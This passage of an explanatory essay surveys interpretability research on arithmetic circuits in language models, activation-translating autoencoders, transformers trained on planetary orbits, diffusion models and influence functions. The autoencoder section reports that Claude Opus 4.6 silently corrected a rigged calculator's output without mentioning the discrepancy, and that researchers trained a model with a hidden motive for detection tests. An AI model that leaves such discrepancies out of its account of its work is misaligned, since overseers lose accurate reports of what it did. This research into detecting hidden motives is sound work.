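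Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the sum through the model. Attention steps bring the two helices to the equals sign, the neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this to an answer. They could not determine exactly how the neurons turn two helices into one, but they suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities.

### One procedure or many rules

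The two accounts overlap. Both papers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that about 1% of the neurons do most of the computation. A neuron that follows the circle repeating every 10 might be active mainly for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6, so on a chart it would look like a last-digit heuristic. If it followed the circle repeating every 100, it would look like a heuristic for a range of answers. The trace of 36 + 59 also fits both accounts, since one path gives the last digit of the sum and the other its approximate size.

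Researchers disagree about whether the neurons work together as a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated, and consider the circular patterns that earlier researchers had found to be only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the neurons jointly carry out one procedure. Listing what individual neurons respond to can't settle the disagreement. In the pizza network that Yip and colleagues analysed, the 512 neurons together approximated the area under a curve, but each would have looked like a separate partial rule to anyone who charted it alone.

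Yip and colleagues could show this because they knew what each neuron contributed to the total. Nobody has done the same for a language model. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves fitted to the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance those neurons gave it. That is good evidence that the helix matters, but a quarter of the neurons' contribution remains unexplained. The helix for the sum also has less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock procedure may be one of several methods that a model uses at once.

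The findings may also differ because the studies tested different tasks. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and answers up to 1,000, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on sums of two numbers below 100. On some other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard statistical summary. Both accounts can be true if a shared geometry organises much of simple addition and a looser collection of rules handles the rest. Both may fail for models that read each digit as a separate token, as Gemma-2-9B does.

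### Could a person add this way?

Each heuristic is a stated rule, but a person could make little use of the full list. It would have about 2,900 labelled entries for each operation, and the user would need to know how much each one adds to every possible answer. Many entries also depend on the answer itself, so someone who doesn't yet know what 226 − 68 is can't apply a rule for answers between 150 and 180. The neuron for that rule activates because of a calculation on the outputs of earlier layers, and its label doesn't include that calculation.

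The short version of the 36 + 59 trace is much easier to use. A person can estimate that the sum is a little over 90, work out that it ends in 5, and answer 95. But it leaves out how to make the estimate, the step where a model is likely to make errors.

The clock formula is short and complete, but it describes a perfect adder, and GPT-J gets almost one sum in five wrong. To predict GPT-J's answers, including the wrong ones, someone would need details that all these summaries omit, or would have to run the model. Nobody needs any of this to add two numbers, because the school method is shorter and more accurate.

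### Translating activations into English

Tracing a calculation takes expert work, and a model's own explanation may be wrong. Researchers have therefore trained language models to translate activations into English. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. These models matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of uncovering what a model conceals.

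In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two extra copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activations at one point in a text into a few paragraphs of English. The other reconstructs the activations from the English alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the trained pair recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

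Such a translator adds to the computation needed to run the original model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it generates hundreds of tokens for every point it reads. It is also no easier to understand than the original model. A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the translator is itself a black box and tends to guess when it doesn't know what is going on.

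The translations do pick up real information. In one test, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate trace confirmed this. They revealed this intermediate result but not the method that produced it. In another test, an automated investigator tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them.

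But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the translations with the texts that the model had been reading, they found a substantial rate of false claims, which hardly changed during training. The translations got broad themes right more often than details such as names and quotations. Errors about a text are easy to catch, but there is no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, add that the oracles' answers come with no measure of confidence. The best remedy in their tests was to have the oracle score a list of possible answers, which someone must know in advance.

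Changes to the training have reduced the errors. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the activations, then have a separate model answer questions about it. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as a test at all. A text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. An earlier experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is consistent with this objection. Descriptions from a similar system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple formulas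 fitted directly to the activations classified them better than the descriptions did.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any steps, and checked whether the translations mentioned a plausible technique for each problem. The translations did so more often early in training and less often later, even though reconstruction kept improving. A technique counted if it was plausible, whether or not the model had used it, so a translation that mentioned carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 would count.

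## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction with and without a law of force

Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and accounts for the orbits of planets almost perfectly. If researchers find no short rule in a network trained on orbits, the reason is therefore not that orbits are too complicated to have one, though that may be the reason for networks trained on other subjects.

Decades before Newton, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its position without any notion of force. But the ellipses don't explain why planets move as they do, and they can't be used to predict tides or the fall of an apple. Newton's law explains all of these and implies the ellipses.

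### Good predictions, bad forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so the 109-million-parameter transformer could predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word.

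The model predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that a planet stays put.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer, which means training a finished network further on a small new dataset. They gave it the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points badly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of predictions gave five other formulas:

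| Sample | Formula for the force |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five leave out distance altogether. The search method found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to a simple program with direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method did not cause the failure.

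Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, similar to the partial rules other researchers found in language models' arithmetic. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network with fixed parameters. It seems more likely that no short formula fits its predictions well, and that each search fitted chance features of its own sample.

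A simpler dataset, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system, still led to a wrong formula, m₁/e^r. The researchers also gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying what those ten numbers were. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although such models can recite Newton's law when asked.

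### A test of inductive bias

A network could fail at predicting forces for many reasons, so Vafa and colleagues' main test uses many made-up tasks. Countless rules fit any limited set of examples, so a learning method must favour some rules over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on the quantities in Newton's theory.

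The test is easiest to follow in a simpler setting that the researchers also used, where a piece moves along a row of five squares. It starts on the first square and at each move goes one square left, goes one square right, or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next move in such sequences. They then labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the transformer on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of its final square, and checked which labels it gave to other sequences. They did this 100 times, with new random labels each time.

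A network that represents the piece's position should give two sequences the same label whenever they end on the same square, and often different labels when they end on different squares. The transformer always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

For orbits, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies take the place of the square, because under Newton's laws they determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each using a different simple function of these quantities as the answer, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the transformer on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

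Results from the board game Othello suggest why. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one, and predicting the next move requires only the legal moves.

### A network made of pairs

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) did get Newton's law out of a network. They used NASA's records from 1980 to 2013 of 31 bodies in the real solar system: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained the network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three.

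Their network contains one adjustable number for each body and a small neural network that handles one pair of bodies at a time. This pair function takes the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them, and outputs an interaction. The bodies form 465 pairs, and the same function serves them all. The rest of the calculation is fixed:

1. The interaction on one body of a pair is equal and opposite to the interaction on the other.
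2. The network adds up all the interactions on each body.
3. It divides the total by the body's own number to get the body's acceleration.

The first step applies Newton's third law of motion. The third step applies his second law, which says that acceleration is force divided by mass, so the adjustable numbers serve as masses and the pair function serves as the force. Nobody gave the network the real masses or a formula for the force. Training adjusted these numbers and the function until the accelerations matched the observed ones.

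The predicted orbits were good for a few months and then drifted. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, with the largest errors for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as small moons.

### From network to formula

The pair function is still a neural network that nobody can read. To replace it, Lemos and colleagues used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They recorded the pair function's inputs and outputs on 500 new cases, then used a program called PySR to search for formulas built from the inputs, constants and the four operations of arithmetic.

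PySR works by a kind of artificial evolution. As Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, it repeatedly evolves a population of formulas, simplifies them and tunes their constants. It keeps the most accurate formula of each length. A longer formula can nearly always fit the numbers a little better, so accuracy alone would favour very long ones. PySR therefore scores each formula by how much it improves on the next shorter one. *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) gives the definition:

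score = −(change in the logarithm of the error) / (change in length)

Suppose a network's outputs for the pull between two bodies at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 are 36.2, 8.9, 4.1 and 0.9. The true law is 36/r², which gives 36, 9, 4 and 1, so the network is slightly wrong each time. If length is the number of constants, variables and operations, these are the best-fitting formulas of four simple kinds:

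| Formula | Length | Average squared error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5 | 1 | 195 | – |
| 30.4/r | 3 | 31.8 | 0.91 |
| 36.2/(r × r) | 5 | 0.0097 | 4.05 |
| 36.3/(r × r) − 0.06 | 7 | 0.0076 | 0.12 |

The last formula has the smallest error, but its extra term only fits the network's mistakes. The inverse-square formula has by far the highest score.

In the real search, PySR tried over a hundred million formulas. The one with the highest score had the form of Newton's law. For the part of the force along one direction, x, it reads:

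Fₓ = −G m₁m₂x/(r × r × r)

G is a constant, and the search found a value close to the true one. The factor x/r only gives the direction, which leaves the square of the distance in the denominator.

This formula predicted the three test years more accurately than the network it came from, just as the clock formula did better than the modular-addition network. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the pair function with the formula and trained the masses again. The average error in the masses fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those calculated from Newton's law with the correct masses.

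Lemos and colleagues estimate that searching for a formula directly in the orbits would take orders of magnitude longer than training a network first. Trying out formulas is slow, whereas calculus can adjust a network's parameters and all the masses together. The network then reduces the search to one small function of two bodies.

### Which choices made the difference

The two studies differ in almost everything, including the data, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. But Lemos and colleagues stress that they succeeded only because they built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They fed the network displacements between bodies, rotated the data at random during training so that no direction was special, and used logarithms to handle the huge range of distances. This left the network mainly to learn how the force depends on distance and the two masses. They also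 knew which part of the network to examine, because they had designed that part to represent the force.

No part of Vafa and colleagues' transformer has that role. It predicts the next position token from up to a thousand previous ones. Three studies from 2026 examine how much such a network would have to change to learn the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first addressed the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as a set of random numbers, so neighbouring positions look as unrelated as distant ones. Even in Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the best linear readout of the tokens accounted for only 86% of the variation in true position. A network without accurate positions can't compute accurate distances, let alone their squares. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the tokens with coordinates. Small errors then built up until the predicted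 orbits ended in the sun or left it altogether, but adding noise to the training inputs prevented this.

The change that mattered most was to limit how far back the network could look. If the time step is short, two positions are enough to predict the next:

next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × (time step)²

Without any force, a planet would repeat its last movement exactly, and the acceleration term bends the path. When the network was given only two positions, a linear readout of its activations accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force. With 100 positions, the figure was only about 90%, but a linear readout recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (99.8%). This second network had learned Kepler's description, which is also short. It predicted distant positions better than the first, so training for accuracy alone does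 not favour learning the force.

This success is more limited than that of Lemos and colleagues. All the orbits were around one fixed star of constant mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The equation also shows that any network that predicts well from two positions must more or less compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their readout does not produce a formula and works only for someone who already knows what to look for.

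Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argue instead that the test itself, by fine-tuning the transformer, destroyed knowledge it already had. A linear readout of the original transformer's activations correlated at 0.91 with the true force on unfamiliar systems, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

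That explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than it fits the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on systems with widely varying stars to get those formulas. The formula that Internò and colleagues found also matches Newton's law only in part. It has a 1/r² term, but it adds an expression in distance and mass to that term, where Newton's law multiplies the term by the masses.

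Both groups could still be right, because they measure different things. A readout shows that the activations contain the information. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network uses that information when it learns something new, and they point out that a network may leave much of what can be read from it unused.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and added physics to the training. In one version, the transformer also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This cut the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 across five training runs, in units based on the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The best of nine versions at predicting forces used positions relative to the star and an extra training signal about how each body moves from one moment to the next. After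 fine-tuning, its agreement with the true direction of the force was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the plain transformer. That comparison comes from a single training run, and the result still falls well short of a law of force.

### What a formula adds

A person can use Newton's law without running the network. For example, Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the Sun pulls on each kilogram of Neptune about 30² = 900 times more weakly. Predicting the paths of 31 bodies still takes a computer, as it generally does even for three, but people can read the rule that the computer applies.

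Lemos and colleagues also expect the formula to work at any scale, including that of galaxies, whereas the network is accurate only for inputs like those it was trained on. They did not test the formula on galaxies, and their confidence comes partly from knowing that it is Newton's law. Nobody would have that reassurance with an unknown law. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes the behaviour of such formulas outside the training data as clear, though not necessarily accurate.

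A search can also return a formula when there is no meaningful one to find. Internò and colleagues applied their method to simulations of gas in space. In one simulation, the network predicted the gas well, and the search gave the gas's energy as 1.48 times its pressure, close to the correct 1.5. In a simulation of an exploding star, the networks predicted badly, but the search still produced a neat fraction with no physical meaning.

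The review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) therefore recommends testing any such formula on conditions kept out of the search, and checking its units and its behaviour in extreme cases. The longest formula in the table of scores fails the check on extreme cases. At a distance of 100, it gives a force of about −0.06, which would mean that the two bodies repel each other.

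## Image generators: new pictures built from patches of training pictures

The best formulas for some simple image generators consist mostly of the training pictures themselves, whereas the formulas that researchers recovered for modular addition and gravity contain nothing from the networks' training examples. If learned generalisations depend on specific configurations of data, as Weinberger argues, the dependence should be easy to see in these image generators.

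### Making pictures by removing noise

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a picture and have a network predict the clean picture from the noisy one. Each pixel is a number (or three numbers, for colour), and the noise added to each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.

noisy picture = √α × clean picture + √(1 − α) × noise

The value of α sets the mixture of picture and noise, from only noise at 0 to a clean picture at 1. The network trains on every mixture in between.

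To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise. The network predicts a clean picture, which is only a blur at first. The program moves the noisy picture a small step towards the prediction, raises α a little and runs the network again. After a few dozen steps, no noise remains. The researchers in this section mainly used a version in which nothing random happens after the start, so the starting noise determines the finished picture. They could therefore give a network and a formula the same noise and compare the resulting pictures.

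### Why a perfect denoiser would only make copies

For a finite training set, an exact formula gives the denoiser with the smallest possible squared error. This denoiser averages all the training pictures, weighting each by how likely it is to be the source of the noisy picture.

estimate = w₁ × picture 1 + w₂ × picture 2 + …

wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ/(2(1 − α))) / (e^(−d₁/(2(1 − α))) + e^(−d₂/(2(1 − α))) + …)

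The distance dᵢ is the sum, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the noisy picture and √α times training picture i. The weights always add up to 1. A transformer converts scores into shares of attention in the same way.

When the noise is high, the weights are similar and the estimate is close to the average of the training set. As the noisy picture drifts towards one training picture, that picture's weight rises, so the next step moves the noisy picture closer still. By the end, one training picture has nearly all the weight, and the program outputs an exact copy of it.

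A network that did its training task perfectly could therefore never make a new picture. Real diffusion models do make new pictures, so they must fail at the task in some useful way. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives a possible explanation of how they fail.

### Two constraints

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in a picture. As a result, the output for a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it, and shifting the input picture shifts the output with it. They worked out exactly what the best possible denoiser would be under these two constraints.

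The second constraint makes little difference by itself. The best denoiser that obeys only that one still copies training pictures, but can shift them up, down or sideways. The window matters much more, because each pixel now gets its own set of weights, calculated from its own surroundings. Distant parts of a picture can then follow different training pictures. Under both constraints, the patches can also come from anywhere in those pictures:

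estimate for a pixel = w₁ × centre of patch 1 + w₂ × centre of patch 2 + …

The patches are all the window-sized pieces of the training pictures. The weights follow the same formula as before, except that the distance is now between the window around the pixel and a patch. The only remaining choice is the window size.

Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They prove that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture has the same value as the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

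The formula needs a small correction at the edges of the picture. Networks usually treat everything outside the picture as zeros, so a window that overlaps the edge contains information about its position. The formula therefore compares such a window only with training patches that overlap the edge in the same way.

### Two training pictures, millions of new ones

In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set contains one all-black picture and one all-white picture. The window is 3 by 3 pixels, and the edges wrap round, so the left edge continues at the right. If black is −1 and white is +1, the weights depend only on S, the total of the nine noisy values in the window:

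weight of white = 1 / (1 + e^(−2√α S/(1 − α)))

Suppose S is 0.5, which leans slightly towards white. When α is 0.5, white gets about 80% of the weight. With the same total and less noise, at α = 0.9, white gets 99.99%, so a slight lean early on turns into pure white.

The equation is the same for the perfect denoiser, but S is the total for the whole picture. All the pixels share that total, so they all turn the same colour and the result is one of the two training pictures. With windows, each pixel has its own total, so one region can turn black while another turns white. In the finished picture, every pixel must have the majority colour of its window. A single black pixel on a white background breaks this rule because its window contains eight white pixels. Vertical stripes satisfy the rule if each is at least two pixels wide. A picture 32 pixels wide has 4,870,846 such arrangements, counting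 shifted versions separately and including the two plain pictures. These are only a small part of all the pictures that satisfy the rule.

### Predicting a network's pictures one by one

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two kinds of convolutional network. Their ResNet has eight layers, and each output pixel can depend on a patch of at most 17 by 17 input pixels. In their U-Net, each output pixel can in principle depend on the whole 32-by-32 picture. They trained both on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA).

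The windows shrink as the noise disappears, so the broad layout of a picture forms first and the details last. Kamb and Ganguli could not predict the windows' size, so they fitted it to each trained network at every step. When other researchers later fitted the formula to a network trained on CIFAR10, the windows over ten steps were 32, 32, 32, 29, 25, 17, 13, 9, 7 and 3 pixels wide.

Kamb and Ganguli then gave each network and its formula the same 100 samples of noise. They measured the agreement between the two pictures by r², which is 1 for perfect agreement. These are the median values:

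| Training pictures | Network | Patches from anywhere | Patches from the same position | Perfect denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Digits | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Clothes | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Clothes | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Animals and vehicles | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Animals and vehicles | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
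| Faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Faces | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

These are impressive results for a formula with almost nothing to adjust, especially since many of the pictures look nothing like any training picture. The networks produced the pictures in 150 steps. With 20 steps, most of the scores are lower (0.82 for the U-Net on CIFAR10, for example), and Kamb and Ganguli don't know why.

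The U-Net trained on faces is the one case where patches from the same position work better. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every training picture, and the U-Net can use the distant edges of the picture to locate a pixel, whereas the ResNet's windows are too small for that. Edges matter for digits too. When Kamb and Ganguli trained a ResNet on digits with edges that wrap round, both the network and the formula produced something closer to a texture than to digits, and the agreement between them fell to 0.77.

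The formula also predicts the networks' mistakes. Image generators are notorious for producing hands with the wrong number of fingers, and the networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms. Given the same noise, the formula produced them too. In the late steps the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a leg doesn't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

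The formula agrees less well with networks that use attention, which lets any part of a picture affect any other. Kamb and Ganguli tried it on a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR10, using the window sizes they had fitted to their ResNet. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the formula's mosaic and smoothed the background. In other cases, its picture looked little like the formula's. According to the abstract of a later talk by Kamb, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, the theory also predicts the pictures that more powerful diffusion models make early in their training.

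### Where the windows come from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the windows to the design of the networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues disagree in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025). They point out that transformers also generate new pictures without built-in windows, and that most U-Nets can draw on the whole picture. They argue that networks learn to use nearby pixels because those are the pixels that help in most photographs.

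Their argument starts from a much simpler denoiser, the Wiener filter, which calculates each clean pixel as a fixed weighted sum of the noisy ones. It treats a picture as a mixture of patterns, such as overall brightness or a contrast between top and bottom, and keeps a share of each:

share kept = variance of the pattern / (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a variance of 1, the filter keeps 90% of a pattern whose variance across the training pictures is 9, but only 9% of one whose variance is 0.1. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the patterns that vary most are broad and smooth. In heavy noise, only these patterns survive, and the filter estimates each pixel from a wide window around it. As the noise fades, finer patterns survive too and the window shrinks towards the pixel, although nobody designed the filter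 to do this.

Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each input pixel affects each output pixel in a trained network. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar windows of influential input pixels, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. In a network trained on centred faces, however, the output near one eye depended on pixels around the other eye, which is far away but usually looks much the same.

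Their most convincing experiment changed the data but kept the network design. They added a faint W to every CIFAR10 picture, giving each W a single random colour, so that pixels at opposite ends of the letter carried information about each other. A U-Net trained from scratch on these pictures developed a W-shaped window, so a convolutional design evidently doesn't force a network to rely on nearby pixels.

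They then built a new formula. It uses the Wiener filter to choose which pixels to compare, so nobody has to fit windows to a trained network. It also compares each pixel only with the same position in the training pictures, because allowing shifts had not improved the results. They compared several methods with a trained U-Net without attention, averaging r² over 128 samples:

| Method | CIFAR10 | Faces | Digits |
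| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula does far worse here on CIFAR10 and digits than in their own tests, and even the Wiener filter does better. Several differences could contribute. Lukoianov and colleagues trained their own, differently built network and used only ten steps, and Kamb and Ganguli had found weaker agreement when their networks took fewer steps. The two groups may also have calculated r² differently. Lukoianov and colleagues' version can be negative, which means it falls when a picture has the right shapes but the wrong contrast. Kamb and Ganguli describe their figures as correlations, which would be unaffected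 by such an error. Whatever the reason, the formula may not predict 90% of what other convolutional image generators do.

The new formula still needs a cut-off for which pixels count as relevant, and the best value differs between datasets. In a separate comparison, raising the cut-off from 0.02 to 0.05 improved r² on CIFAR10 from 0.67 to 0.77 but lowered it on digits from 0.42 to 0.21. On CIFAR10, the formula's pictures were also only about half as far from the nearest training picture as the second U-Net's, so the formula underestimates how new a network's pictures are.

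The W experiment shows that data can shape the windows, but the network's design may still matter for other things. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that the design affects picture quality.

### Which pictures matter

The second U-Net in the table started from different random numbers but learned from the same pictures, and it turned the same noise into nearly the same results. This helps show how a learned generalisation depends on its training data, because the accidents of training that make two digit classifiers' parameters so different have little effect on the output here.

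*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which sets out a common framework for formulas of this kind, notes that diffusion models often produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when they were trained on parts of a dataset with no pictures in common. So a network can depend closely on the kind of pictures in its training set without depending much on any particular one.

The patch formula suggests a reason. Half of CIFAR10 still contains tens of millions of patches, and a small piece of sky or fur from one photograph is much like a piece from another. The Wiener filter uses only averages and correlations, which hardly change from one large sample to another. This would no longer hold with very few training pictures. For example, a network trained on only the black picture would generate completely different images from one trained on only the white picture.

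This dependence is weaker than Weinberger's phrase "specific configurations of data" suggests. The formula contains every training picture, but most are replaceable.

### A short rule that is expensive to apply

The rule compares the surroundings of each pixel with every training patch and averages the centres of the patches, giving the closest matches the most weight. It is short only if the training data don't count as part of it, because using it requires the whole training set. CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures take up about 154 million bytes.

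It also takes a lot of arithmetic. The 50,000 pictures contain about 51 million patches of any given size, and each must be compared with 1,024 windows in the new picture, which makes about 52 billion comparisons per step. A label that limits the search to one of CIFAR10's ten categories cuts this to a tenth. In rough timings by Lukoianov and colleagues, Kamb and Ganguli's formula took 78 times as long as a trained network to make a CIFAR10 picture, and over 500 times as long to make a larger picture of a face. Their own formula took 37 and 108 times as long. Nobody had optimised these programs, and a faster search for similar patches would narrow the gap.

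A procedure can be short to describe and still take a lot of computation to run, as with the program that plays Go by trying every continuation. Training compresses the comparison with millions of patches into a fixed set of parameters, and running the network with those parameters is the quickest known way to get something close to the formula's answer. Weinberger is therefore right that people need the model in practice, although in this case they need it for speed and can already state what it does.

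Rules can take less computation than the network in some cases. The Wiener filter needs the training pictures only once, to calculate the correlations between pixels. On CIFAR10 it took about a fifth as long as the network, though its r² was only 0.41. On the larger faces its r² was much better, at 0.82, but it took almost five times as long as the network. Rules can also save time when there is very little training data. *Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers generators that learn from a single picture, where training a network takes several hours and patch methods need no training.

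People can also use the formula to work out general facts without making any pictures. For example, it implies that a denoiser restricted to 3-by-3 windows and trained on the black and white pictures will never finish with a lone black pixel on a white background, whatever noise it starts from. Sampling could only show that no such pixel had appeared so far.

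## Tracing a model's answers to particular training examples

Image generators can do without most of their individual training pictures, but other models may depend more on particular examples. A language model's answer to a question about the height of Mount Everest, for instance, may depend on a handful of identifiable documents. The obvious test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. An example's influence on an output is how much the output changes if developers remove the example or give it more weight in training.

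Testing 50,000 examples this way would take at least 50,000 training runs, and in practice many more, because the random start also affects the results.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics to neural networks. The influence function estimates how fast the error on a test input would change if training gave one example, z, slightly more weight:

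influence of z = −g(test) · H⁻¹ g(z)

The last factor, g(z), is a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the error on z would rise if that parameter increased. These rates tend to be large when the model fits z badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence.

H describes how the average error over the whole training set curves as the parameters move. In a direction where it curves steeply, even a small move would make the model much worse on the other examples. Multiplying by H⁻¹ (roughly, dividing by the curvature) keeps moves in such directions small and allows larger ones in directions where they would raise the error on the other examples less.

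The factor g(test) converts the change in the parameters into a change in the test error. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters to reduce the error on z. Removing one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so multiplying its influence by −1/n estimates the effect of removing it.

Suppose a model has one parameter and outputs it as its guess for every input. Trained to minimise squared error on 100 numbers that average 5, it guesses 5. If one of those numbers is 10 and the test number is 6, then g(z) is 2 × (5 − 10) = −10, H is 2, and g(test) is 2 × (5 − 6) = −2, so the influence is −10. Removing the 10 should therefore raise the test error by 10/100 = 0.1, from 1 to 1.1. The other 99 numbers average about 4.95, so retraining on them gives an actual test error of 1.104.

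The formula assumes that training has found the single best setting of the parameters and that the error curves upwards in every direction from there. Ordinary neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a simple digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a network of 2,616 parameters that broke both assumptions, the correlation was 0.86, although they retrained it from its existing parameters rather than from scratch.

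Koh and Liang also used the method to find the cause of a fault they had planted. Their model used 127 facts about a diabetic patient to predict whether the patient would soon return to hospital. The training data included 24 young children, of whom three had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 facts had larger weights than being a child. But when they traced one of the wrong answers to the training data, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential of the roughly 20,000 patients.

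This model was a logistic regression, so anyone could write down its whole formula. An answer can therefore depend on a few particular records even when the generalisation is easy to state.

### Pictures that a network has to memorise

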